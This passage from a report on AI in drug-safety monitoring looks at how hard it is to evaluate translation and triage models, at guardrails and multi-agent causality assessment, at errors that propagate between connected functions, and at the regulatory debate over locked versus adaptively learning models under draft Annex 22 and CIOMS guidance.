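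*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) shows the effort involved. It tested a language model that turned Japanese case reports into English narratives. For each of 210 cases, two bilingual drug-safety experts reviewed the existing human translation to establish a reliable reference, and two more reviewers then judged the model's version. A senior expert settled disagreements. That makes at least 840 readings for one function, one language and one version. The paper thanks 24 staff of the drug company GSK and several students for taking part.

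Paleyes and colleagues list access to experts as a common bottleneck in labelling. They consider it rarely feasible to combine several experts' labels for large datasets, although this is standard in medical imaging. Hiring more non-specialist staff wouldn't solve the problem for the Japanese reports, because few people both know the language and are trained in drug safety.

### Text with no single right answer

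A MedDRA code can usually be compared with a short list of acceptable codes. CIOMS points out that a summary or translation typically has no single correct version, so evaluators often use several measures at once. Some count how many words the text shares with a reference written by a person, which can reward the wrong text. Suppose the reference summary is "The patient lost consciousness on day 3 and spent the night in hospital":

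| Machine-written summary | Words shared with the reference | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient lost consciousness on day 3 and spent the night at home" | 11 of 13 | No |
| "On the third day she fainted, and the hospital kept her until morning" | 6 of 13 | Yes |

The model studied by Hakim and colleagues scored 0.39 on BLEU, a common measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and they describe this as a sign of relatively high quality. Yet expert reviewers found at least one error in the drug names in 59% of cases, in the dates or times in 60%, and in the adverse events in 66%. The model was small by current standards, and the sample favoured serious cases, so these error rates may not apply to newer systems. But a word-overlap score could miss such errors in any model's output.

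*Confident but unsupported*, a study of language models that assess drug-induced liver injury, warns that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate what they show. Such an answer would pass a check that only confirms the cited records exist. A specialist has to read the records to judge whether they support the answer.

Hakim and colleagues built three automatic safeguards, or guardrails, around their model:

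- One measured how much an incoming document differed from known case reports, to keep out unsuitable material. Given one case report and one unrelated document, it would rate the unrelated one as more unusual about 80% of the time.
- One compared the drug names in the Japanese and English texts, using dictionaries. In a sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the model had invented.
- One measured the model's uncertainty about each word or part of a word. The more accurate translations tended to have *higher* uncertainty, so sending only uncertain texts to reviewers could have let the worst ones through.

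The drug-name check is the most promising because it uses a fixed comparison instead of the model's confidence. But twenty cases are too few to show that it always works. Even if every case had contained an invented name, catching them all would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 83%. The check also missed some misspelled names.

Every guardrail adds monitoring work. For example, someone has to add new drugs to the dictionary used to check drug names, or the check will fail on the products whose side effects are least known. With three guardrails for each of twenty functions, the department would have another 60 components to maintain.

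### Pipelines of language-model agents

Developers are now combining several language-model agents in one system. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) outlines a design in which agents search scientific articles, device reports and drug interaction databases for safety information. The review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* suggests that narrow tasks such as finding labelling errors may be easier to put into practice than autonomous reasoning, partly because people can check the results against structured references. Narrow functions are easier to monitor individually, but a department may need more of them.

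*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes one of the most detailed tests so far, in which four agents help to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. The first summarises the scientific literature, the second looks for the reaction in the drug's label, the third decides whether a doctor could observe the reaction, and the fourth weighs the evidence in the case. A junior human assessor then uses the agents' reasoning to score the ten questions of the Naranjo scale, and the total places the case in one of four categories from Doubtful to Definite.

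On 1,562 drug–event pairs from 215 FDA reports, the final category matched the experts' in 79.4%. Agreement was complete on six of the ten questions. For the other four, it was as follows:

| Naranjo question | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| 1: Is the reaction already known? | 89.3% |
| 2: Did it begin after the drug was given? | 96.8% |
| 5: Could something else have caused it? | 85.4% |
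| 10: Is there objective evidence of it? | 96.8% |

Multiplying these four figures gives 71.5%, almost exactly the 71.6% of pairs for which the total scores matched. Errors on the questions add up as they would across steps in a chain, although the questions are not sequential steps. About one in five final categories differed from the experts', even though the system met all the targets that Lopez and colleagues had set for questions 2 to 10.

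Some of the agreement is also less impressive than it looks. On five questions, both sides gave only zeros, usually because the reports lack the necessary information. Lopez and colleagues say the high agreement on timing may partly reflect the same default to zero, since the reports rarely give treatment dates. One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. A junior assessor drafted the expert scores, and a junior assessor also scored the agents' evidence. If the same person did both, their habits could have raised the agreement further.

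The researchers also tested whether showing a model similar cases already scored by experts would help. Agreement with the experts on question 10 rose from 18% to 100%, but the researchers had chosen the 60 pairs because the first scores disagreed with the experts' on at least one question, so improvement was likely. The example cases came from the same set of reports used for testing, although the system excluded the report it was assessing. The researchers also couldn't trace the improved scores back to the original runs. A department that adds each finished case to its store of examples would have to keep its test cases out, or its test results could improve without the system getting better at new cases.

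Monitoring becomes harder still when agents choose their own steps. Naveed and colleagues warn that a good final answer can hide repeated loops, unnecessary tool use or an unsafe action, so monitoring has to cover the whole sequence of steps. If an agent can use any of five tools at each of three steps, there are 125 possible sequences. A department that receives 500 reports a week would see each sequence only four times on average, and some perhaps never. CIOMS suggests contingency plans for failures in multi-agent systems.

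### Can the functions check each other?

The connections that spread errors between functions can also help detect them. If the extraction function records an overnight hospital stay and triage marks the case as non-serious, at least one of them is probably wrong. Software can check every report for such contradictions without reference labels. These checks require at least two functions, and more of them become possible as functions are added.

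The benefit can be large when the errors are independent. Suppose the extraction function misses 5% of hospital stays and the triage model, reading the same text separately, misses 10%. Both will miss only 0.5% of stays. A person can review the cases where only one found a stay.

Now suppose the translation function drops the sentence about the hospital in 30 of the 1,000 cases. The two functions that read the translation cannot find a stay that it omits, so both miss the stay in about 35 cases. A third function that missed 10% of the stays in the translated text would reduce this only to about 30, and adding more functions that read the same translation could not reduce it below 30. A function that read the original Portuguese could find some of the omitted stays.

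This is roughly what happened in Singh and Pawar's chain. The fourth agent reviewed each report for consistency without seeing the company filings, and the false figures were about as easy to detect after its review as before. A calculation based on a false figure agrees with that figure, so a consistency check finds no contradiction.

Shared models can cause the same problem. MARCA has four agents but only two underlying models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent that summarises the literature and the agent that weighs the evidence both use Gemini, and the second reads the first's summary. If Gemini's output is wrong about how a drug works, both agents may make the same mistake. An update to Gemini could also change both agents at once. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* points out that most safety benchmarks for clinical language models test only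 one model in one set-up, so published results may not help the department predict the effect of such an update.

Using models from different suppliers reduces this risk but may not remove it. Singh and Pawar asked five models to find the false figures immediately after the first step, when the errors were easiest to detect. The models detected 71% to 98% of false percentages but only 49% to 86% of false dollar amounts, which often looked plausible. Singh and Pawar didn't report how often the models missed the same figures, but a plausible error is hard for any model to detect without the source.

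Shared training data can also lead functions to make the same error, as with the coding model and its checker. Comparisons between functions can become less useful when the department connects its systems more closely. If triage starts using the extracted facts instead of working from the text directly, the two functions' outputs will contradict each other less often, even if neither function has improved.

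The department can use labelled reports to measure how often functions fail on the same cases. If two functions each miss 20 of 200 serious cases and their errors are independent, they should miss about two of the same cases. If they miss 12 of the same cases, they share a weakness, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The department can also plant errors at the start of a test copy of the chain, for example by deleting the hospital stay from 50 translations, and count how many are detected by any later check.

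## Locking the model or letting it learn within limits

A department with twenty connected AI functions could simplify its monitoring by locking them all, so that none learns in use and people test every new version before release. If triage recall fell between two releases, the department could rule out automatic learning as the cause and check the incoming reports, the prompts and the functions earlier in the chain. Regulators have proposed such a rule for critical uses of AI in the manufacture of medicines. Whether drug safety should adopt it depends largely on how soon a department can detect a faulty update.

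### The argument for locking

Validation covers one version of a model. When specialists measure a recall of 90%, that result applies only to the parameters they tested. Training the small classifier described earlier on one correct example about a rash made it miss a serious report that it would have caught beforehand.

Each automatic update puts an untested version of the model into use. A triage model that updates every night has about 365 versions in its first year, and the department has validated one of them.

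The conclusion also depends on the judgement that an organisation should use only versions it has tested where errors can harm patients. Triage errors seem to carry that risk, so on this argument a triage model should not learn while in use.

### What draft Annex 22 would rule out

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI to the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), turns this argument into a rule. The European Commission and PIC/S, a scheme through which medicines inspectorates cooperate, consulted on it from July to October 2025.

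The draft applies to static models, which it defines as "models that do not adapt their performance during use by incorporating new data". Dynamic models are "not covered by this document, and should not be used in critical GMP applications". An application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, large language models and any other models that may give different outputs for identical inputs should not be used in critical applications either.

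Annex 22 covers computerised systems used to manufacture medicines and active substances, not pharmacovigilance, so a company that let its triage model learn overnight would not breach it. The software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026) points out that even for manufacturing, a final Annex 22 would be guidance on interpreting GMP, since the binding duties come from EU legislation. Until it is final, AI in manufacturing falls under the general provisions of Annex 11, last substantively updated in 2011 according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

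The final version of the annex has been delayed. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. In June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI gave the expected date as early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

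The exclusion of dynamic models may also change. The agency held an expert workshop on the annex on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The agency's questions, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, included how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how companies should validate them, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. These open questions don't show that the agency has decided to drop the exclusion.

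### A locked model ages too

Müller and colleagues reply that ruling out dynamic models can itself be risky, because a static model may drift away from the process it is meant to represent. The Maryland hospital models described earlier were static, and their performance declined after more than a year although nobody had changed them.

The argument for locking has a gap, because validation covers only one version of a model on one set of reports. Two years later, an unchanged model is processing different reports, and the old test result is becoming a poorer guide to its current performance. A rule that organisations may use only what they have tested would therefore count against an old locked model as well as an untested update.

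Whether a learning model misses fewer serious reports than a locked one depends partly on how quickly the department reverses a bad update. In a hypothetical example, a department receives 10,000 reports a quarter, 1,000 of them serious. Its locked model loses one percentage point of recall a month, and the department replaces it after a year. The average loss over the year is about 6 points, so the model misses about 240 more serious reports than it would have with its original recall. A learning model adapts as the reports change, but one bad update lowers its recall by 20 points, which adds about 15 missed serious reports a week. The learning model misses fewer serious reports over the year only if the department reverses the bad update within about 15 weeks.

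A quarterly audit might just be able to do that for a fall of 20 points. But many bad updates cause smaller falls, which are harder to detect. In the earlier audit example, a sample of 500 unflagged reports was not enough to reliably detect a fall of 10 points.

A model can also fail when people use it for something new. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a manufacturer's AI tool that rated the risk of deviations from normal procedure. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. It relied on familiar words such as "sterile" and rated events without them low or medium. Staff approved each rating because each looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses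 the tool at a site it was not trained on.

Locking the parameters would not have prevented this. Locking alone also isn't enough under draft Annex 22, the strictest official text. Companies would still regularly monitor a static model's performance and check whether its inputs are still of the kind it was meant for. They would also assess any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. CIOMS also recommends monitoring a static system after deployment, even if it outperformed people in validation.

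Locking still has advantages. A locked model can't learn reviewers' mistakes overnight, an investigator can rerun the exact version that produced a decision, and a change in the model can be ruled out as the cause of a fall in recall. The model's performance declines only as fast as the reports and conventions change.

### How learning within limits works

Bounded learning is a compromise that lets software update the model only under conditions people set in advance. The first condition is a permitted range, which Müller and colleagues call a controlled space. On a production line, this could be a range of temperatures the manufacturer has already validated. The software can reject any recommended temperature outside that range.

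Triage has no direct equivalent, because the model's two answers, "serious" and "not serious", are both always permitted, so no range can exclude a wrong one. The department can instead limit the model's overall behaviour. It might require the model to flag between 12% and 18% of reports as serious, and reject any update that changes the classification of more than 3% of reports. It can also take some decisions away from the model, for example with a fixed rule that puts every report of a death at the front of the queue.

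Within these limits, the software trains a candidate version and runs it beside the live one. Both versions score every incoming report, but only the live version's score affects the queue. Suppose that over a quarter the two disagree on 300 of 10,000 reports. Specialists read those 300 without knowing which version flagged which report, and find 80 serious cases:

| Kind of serious case | Flagged only by the candidate | Flagged only by the live version |
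|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 38 | 9 |
| Threat to life | 10 | 5 |
| Lasting disability | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |

The candidate finds 20 more serious cases overall, which raises recall by 2 points, but it misses 14 disability cases that the current version found. If 60 of the quarter's 1,000 serious reports concern disability, recall for that group has fallen by 23 points. A department that looked only at overall recall would release this version, but it would be rejected under acceptance criteria that allowed no group to lose more than 3 points. Draft Annex 22 provides for separate criteria for subgroups and requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

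Acceptance criteria have to allow for chance. On the syringe production line that Müller and colleagues describe, an updated model could go live only if the line was running within its specification and a quality measure had improved. They say this prevents the system from reacting to random noise. But accepting any improvement is a weak test. If the current and candidate versions of the triage model are equally good and disagree on 80 serious cases, the candidate will still find more of them about 46% of the time. The department could require the candidate to find at least 48 of the 80, which an equally good version would do only about 5% of the time. However, a candidate that truly raised recall by 1.6 points would then pass only a little more than half the time.

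These tests also limit how fast the model can learn. If it updated every night, the department would have about 110 new reports for comparing two versions, only about 11 of them serious. That is far too few to judge an update, let alone its effect on disability cases.

In this example, the update also had to wait until specialists had read the 300 reports, so the model is really a static one that the department retrains often. For functions like triage, much of the disagreement between locking and bounded learning is therefore about how much of the checking can be automated. Reviewers' routine clicks can't replace the specialists' reading, because the clicks are biased towards the live version.

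### Records, stop triggers and going back

Müller and colleagues want the system to record which version was active at any time and which decisions it led to. For triage, a useful record would also include the training data, the test results, the decision threshold, and the person or rule that approved the release.

A stop trigger is a condition that halts learning, such as a flagging rate outside the permitted range, a failed test case, or an audit that finds too many missed reports. The department has to decide whether the trigger only stops further learning or also withdraws the live version. When a vaccination campaign begins, the department might reasonably stop the model learning from the unusual reports but keep the current version running. This prevents the model from learning that fever is harmless, but also from adapting when the reports are changing most.

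If the model itself has gone wrong, Müller and colleagues recommend switching to a stable version that does not learn, and keeping it until staff have found the cause. On some systems, simple rules could replace the model instead. CIOMS suggests returning to fuller human review, retraining the model on recent or difficult examples, or withdrawing the system if the remedies don't work or cost too much.

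Going back to an earlier version doesn't correct the decisions already made. Suppose a faulty triage version ran for three weeks and left about 1,960 of some 2,300 reports unflagged. Reading all the unflagged reports would take about 65 hours at two minutes each. With good version records, the department can identify these reports, run the restored version on them and read the ones it flags first.

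The department should also periodically test its fallback version on current reports to make sure it is still usable. If the department already runs the go-live version as a frozen comparator, it can use those runs to check whether that version is still a safe fallback. CIOMS also wants the organisation's business continuity plan to cover AI components in critical pharmacovigilance processes, so that the work can continue if those components fail.

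### Fixed checks and how they wear out

The easiest way to check an update is to test it on stored reports with known right answers, which would have caught the small classifier's fault. A department might keep 200 short reports that no version may get wrong, such as "the hospital kept me overnight", "admitted with chest pain" and "everything went dark". Software can test each new version on all 200 within minutes and block any that gets one wrong.

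The check is good at stopping known errors from coming back, but it can't estimate recall because staff chose the 200 reports. Even if the 200 were a random sample of such reports, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%.

Larger test sets still become outdated as the reports change. When a labelling convention changes, an old test set can even favour the worse model. Suppose the set contains 40 reports of a night in an emergency department, all labelled as non-serious, and the company then decides that such nights count as hospital stays, which makes the reports serious. A retrained model that correctly flags all 40 is scored as raising 40 false alarms, while the outdated model is scored as raising none. Unless someone relabels the set, the acceptance test may block the update that the new convention requires.

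In a system that learns from its own database, test reports can also leak into training without anyone copying the test set. If the Lisbon patient's email is in the test set and the hospital doctor's report of the same blackout goes into the training data, the model will be tested on a case it has already seen. Removing duplicates helps, but even vigiMatch2025 misses many of them. Draft Annex 22 similarly states that the same physical object generally may not be used for both training and the final test.

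A test set can also leak through repeated use. Suppose a company tests 20 candidate models on the same 500 serious reports and releases the one with the best score. If all 20 have a true recall of 90% and make their errors independently, the best score will still average about 92.5%. The extra 2.5 points are luck and will disappear on new reports. Real candidates make many of the same errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with every candidate tested.

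Draft Annex 22 has several safeguards to keep test data from leaking into training. Companies would restrict access to test data, log who opened it, and record which data they used for testing, when and how often. Staff who had seen the test data would not train the same model, or would do so only together with a colleague who had not. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that requiring test data to be independent of training data conflicts with the use of large language models, whose training data is unknown.

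A department can reduce both problems by keeping two test sets. The first always contains the same reports, so that staff can compare versions over several years, and they relabel it when a convention changes. The second consists of recent reports that specialists have just labelled. The department uses it for one release decision and then adds it to the training data. The second set costs more because every release needs new labels, but it measures performance on the reports arriving now.

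### Approving changes before they happen

A predetermined change control plan sets out in advance how a model may change. The FDA uses these plans for medical devices with AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

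A plan for triage might allow monthly retraining on newly labelled reports in the same languages and for the same kinds of product. It would specify who labels the reports, which tests the retrained model must pass, how far performance may drop for any group of serious cases, and who can stop the release. Adding vaccines or redefining a serious case would fall outside the plan and require full validation.

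The argument for locking the model assumes that people must test each version. Under the plan, the department instead validates a procedure for producing and testing versions, and versions that pass those tests go live. This answers the argument only if the procedure reliably rejects bad versions.

Müller and colleagues list tests of the learning behaviour among the controls recommended by ISPE, the engineering society that published their article. A department could run such a test by feeding two years of old reports through the update procedure month by month and adding deliberate faults, such as a month of wrong labels or a batch without any liver cases. If the procedure blocked six faulty updates out of six, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 54%. If it blocked 50 varied faults out of 50, that lower limit would rise to about 93%. Both figures apply only to the kinds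 of faults that the staff invented.

The FDA's plans don't apply directly to a drug-safety department because, unlike a device maker, which needs the agency's authorisation before selling its product, a company doesn't submit its internal triage software for approval. A plan for triage would be an internal document that an inspector might ask to see. It would still be useful because the department would commit to its limits before anyone had an interest in passing a particular update.

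### The syringe line as a test case

The production line for plastic syringes is an example of bounded learning. The software learns from hundreds of rapidly changing machine signals and recommends new settings. Recommendations outside the validated ranges are blocked. The rest go either to an operator for approval or straight to the machine's controller. The latest approved model makes the recommendations while the software trains a possible replacement on the same data.

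The rollout has several stages. At first, the recommendations are not binding, and experts compare them with their own decisions. Next, an experienced person accepts or rejects each recommendation, and staff use SHAP values and performance measures to see how the models change. The models then update automatically within set limits. Fully closed-loop retraining remains to be investigated.

Output rose by 5% and its variation across shifts fell by 30%. Short stops, in which staff adjust the machine by hand, also became less common. Müller and colleagues conclude that the case study proved dynamic models can help reduce disturbances. This is too strong, because they don't describe a baseline period or a comparison line. Some of the gain could have come from a run of good batches of raw material.

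Even if the whole gain is real, the syringe line can detect a bad update faster than triage can, because every syringe is inspected automatically. Suppose a bad update makes 1% of syringes defective. If inspection recognises every defect, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in the first 500 syringes. At an assumed 100 syringes a minute, that takes five minutes, and the defective syringes never leave the factory.

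Suppose a bad update makes the triage model miss 100 more serious reports a quarter. An audit of 500 of the 8,600 unflagged reports would find about six of these extra misses, or one every two weeks. They would look just like the cases the model was already missing. Some labels would also be delayed until a discharge letter arrived, and meanwhile the reports would stay in the slow queue.

One of the EMA's workshop questions was about high-risk areas of manufacturing where faults are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. That description fits triage better than the syringe line. The case study therefore supports bounded learning mainly where an independent check promptly covers every output.

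The Portuguese translation assistant is more like the syringe line because human translators check every text. But they can miss errors, so the company would still need a sample of independently translated texts to check whether the updates are improving the system.

Müller and colleagues have relevant experience, but they also have a professional interest in how the rules develop and are taking part in the debate about whether to relax the draft. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), one of them, Martin Heitmann, was due to lead the workshop's session on validation and lifecycle management on behalf of ISPE.

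### Binding rules and advice

The binding rules in pharmacovigilance mostly concern results. EU law, for example, requires a company to report a serious suspected side effect within 15 days, whether a person or a model sorted the report. If an update sends a serious case to the slow queue and the company misses the deadline, having followed good advice on AI does not remove the duty. The main documents on how to control the AI itself have less legal force:

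| Document | Legal status | Scope | Updates and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIOMS report, December 2025 | Expert advice | Pharmacovigilance | Measures and limits set in advance, monitoring of static models too, extra checks on whatever has changed |
| Draft Annex 22, July 2025 | Consultation draft | Manufacturing | No dynamic models in critical applications, change control, monitoring of performance and inputs |
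| EMA–FDA principles, January 2026 | Not binding | The whole life of a medicine, including safety monitoring | Performance assessment according to risk, management over the AI's life cycle |
| FDA draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions, January 2025 | Draft, not binding | Drugs and biological products | A plan for keeping the model fit for its purpose over time |

CIOMS gives the most specific guidance on pharmacovigilance and, unlike the draft annex, doesn't object to models learning in use. It describes a dynamic application in which a person confirms or corrects each output and the algorithm learns from the feedback immediately. It sets no general limit on how fast such a system may learn, and it leaves the amount of oversight to a risk assessment. It advises directing oversight at whatever has changed, so if an update affected how the model reads hospital stays, specialists would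 check reports of hospital stays before a general sample.

The EMA and FDA's ten joint principles are much broader. Infor.pl's Polish summary, *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, lists life cycle management among them and calls them a non-binding framework. A department could satisfy principles this general with either a locked or a learning model.

*New EMA Reflection Paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that, under the EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life of a medicine, any use of AI should comply with current legal requirements and take a human-centred approach. Müller and colleagues note that the EMA paper discourages dynamic systems in late-stage clinical trials, so the agency's caution about systems that learn in use extends beyond manufacturing.

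US manufacturing regulations do not specifically address AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that this does not prohibit its use in manufacturing. Companies still have to justify and control the AI they use, as they would any other part of the process. In drug safety, too, the absence of a ban on learning models is not evidence that they work safely.

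The EMA plans to publish more specific guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance as a set of questions and answers, with a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027. Human oversight ranked first in early results from its survey on what the guidance should cover. Industry representatives also asked for guidance on validation, performance monitoring and inspections, according to EMA (2026) notes of a meeting in June. They asked what legal status the answers would have under the proposed European Biotech Act, which would oblige the agency to develop guidance on AI. The agency replied that the answers will contribute to that guidance.
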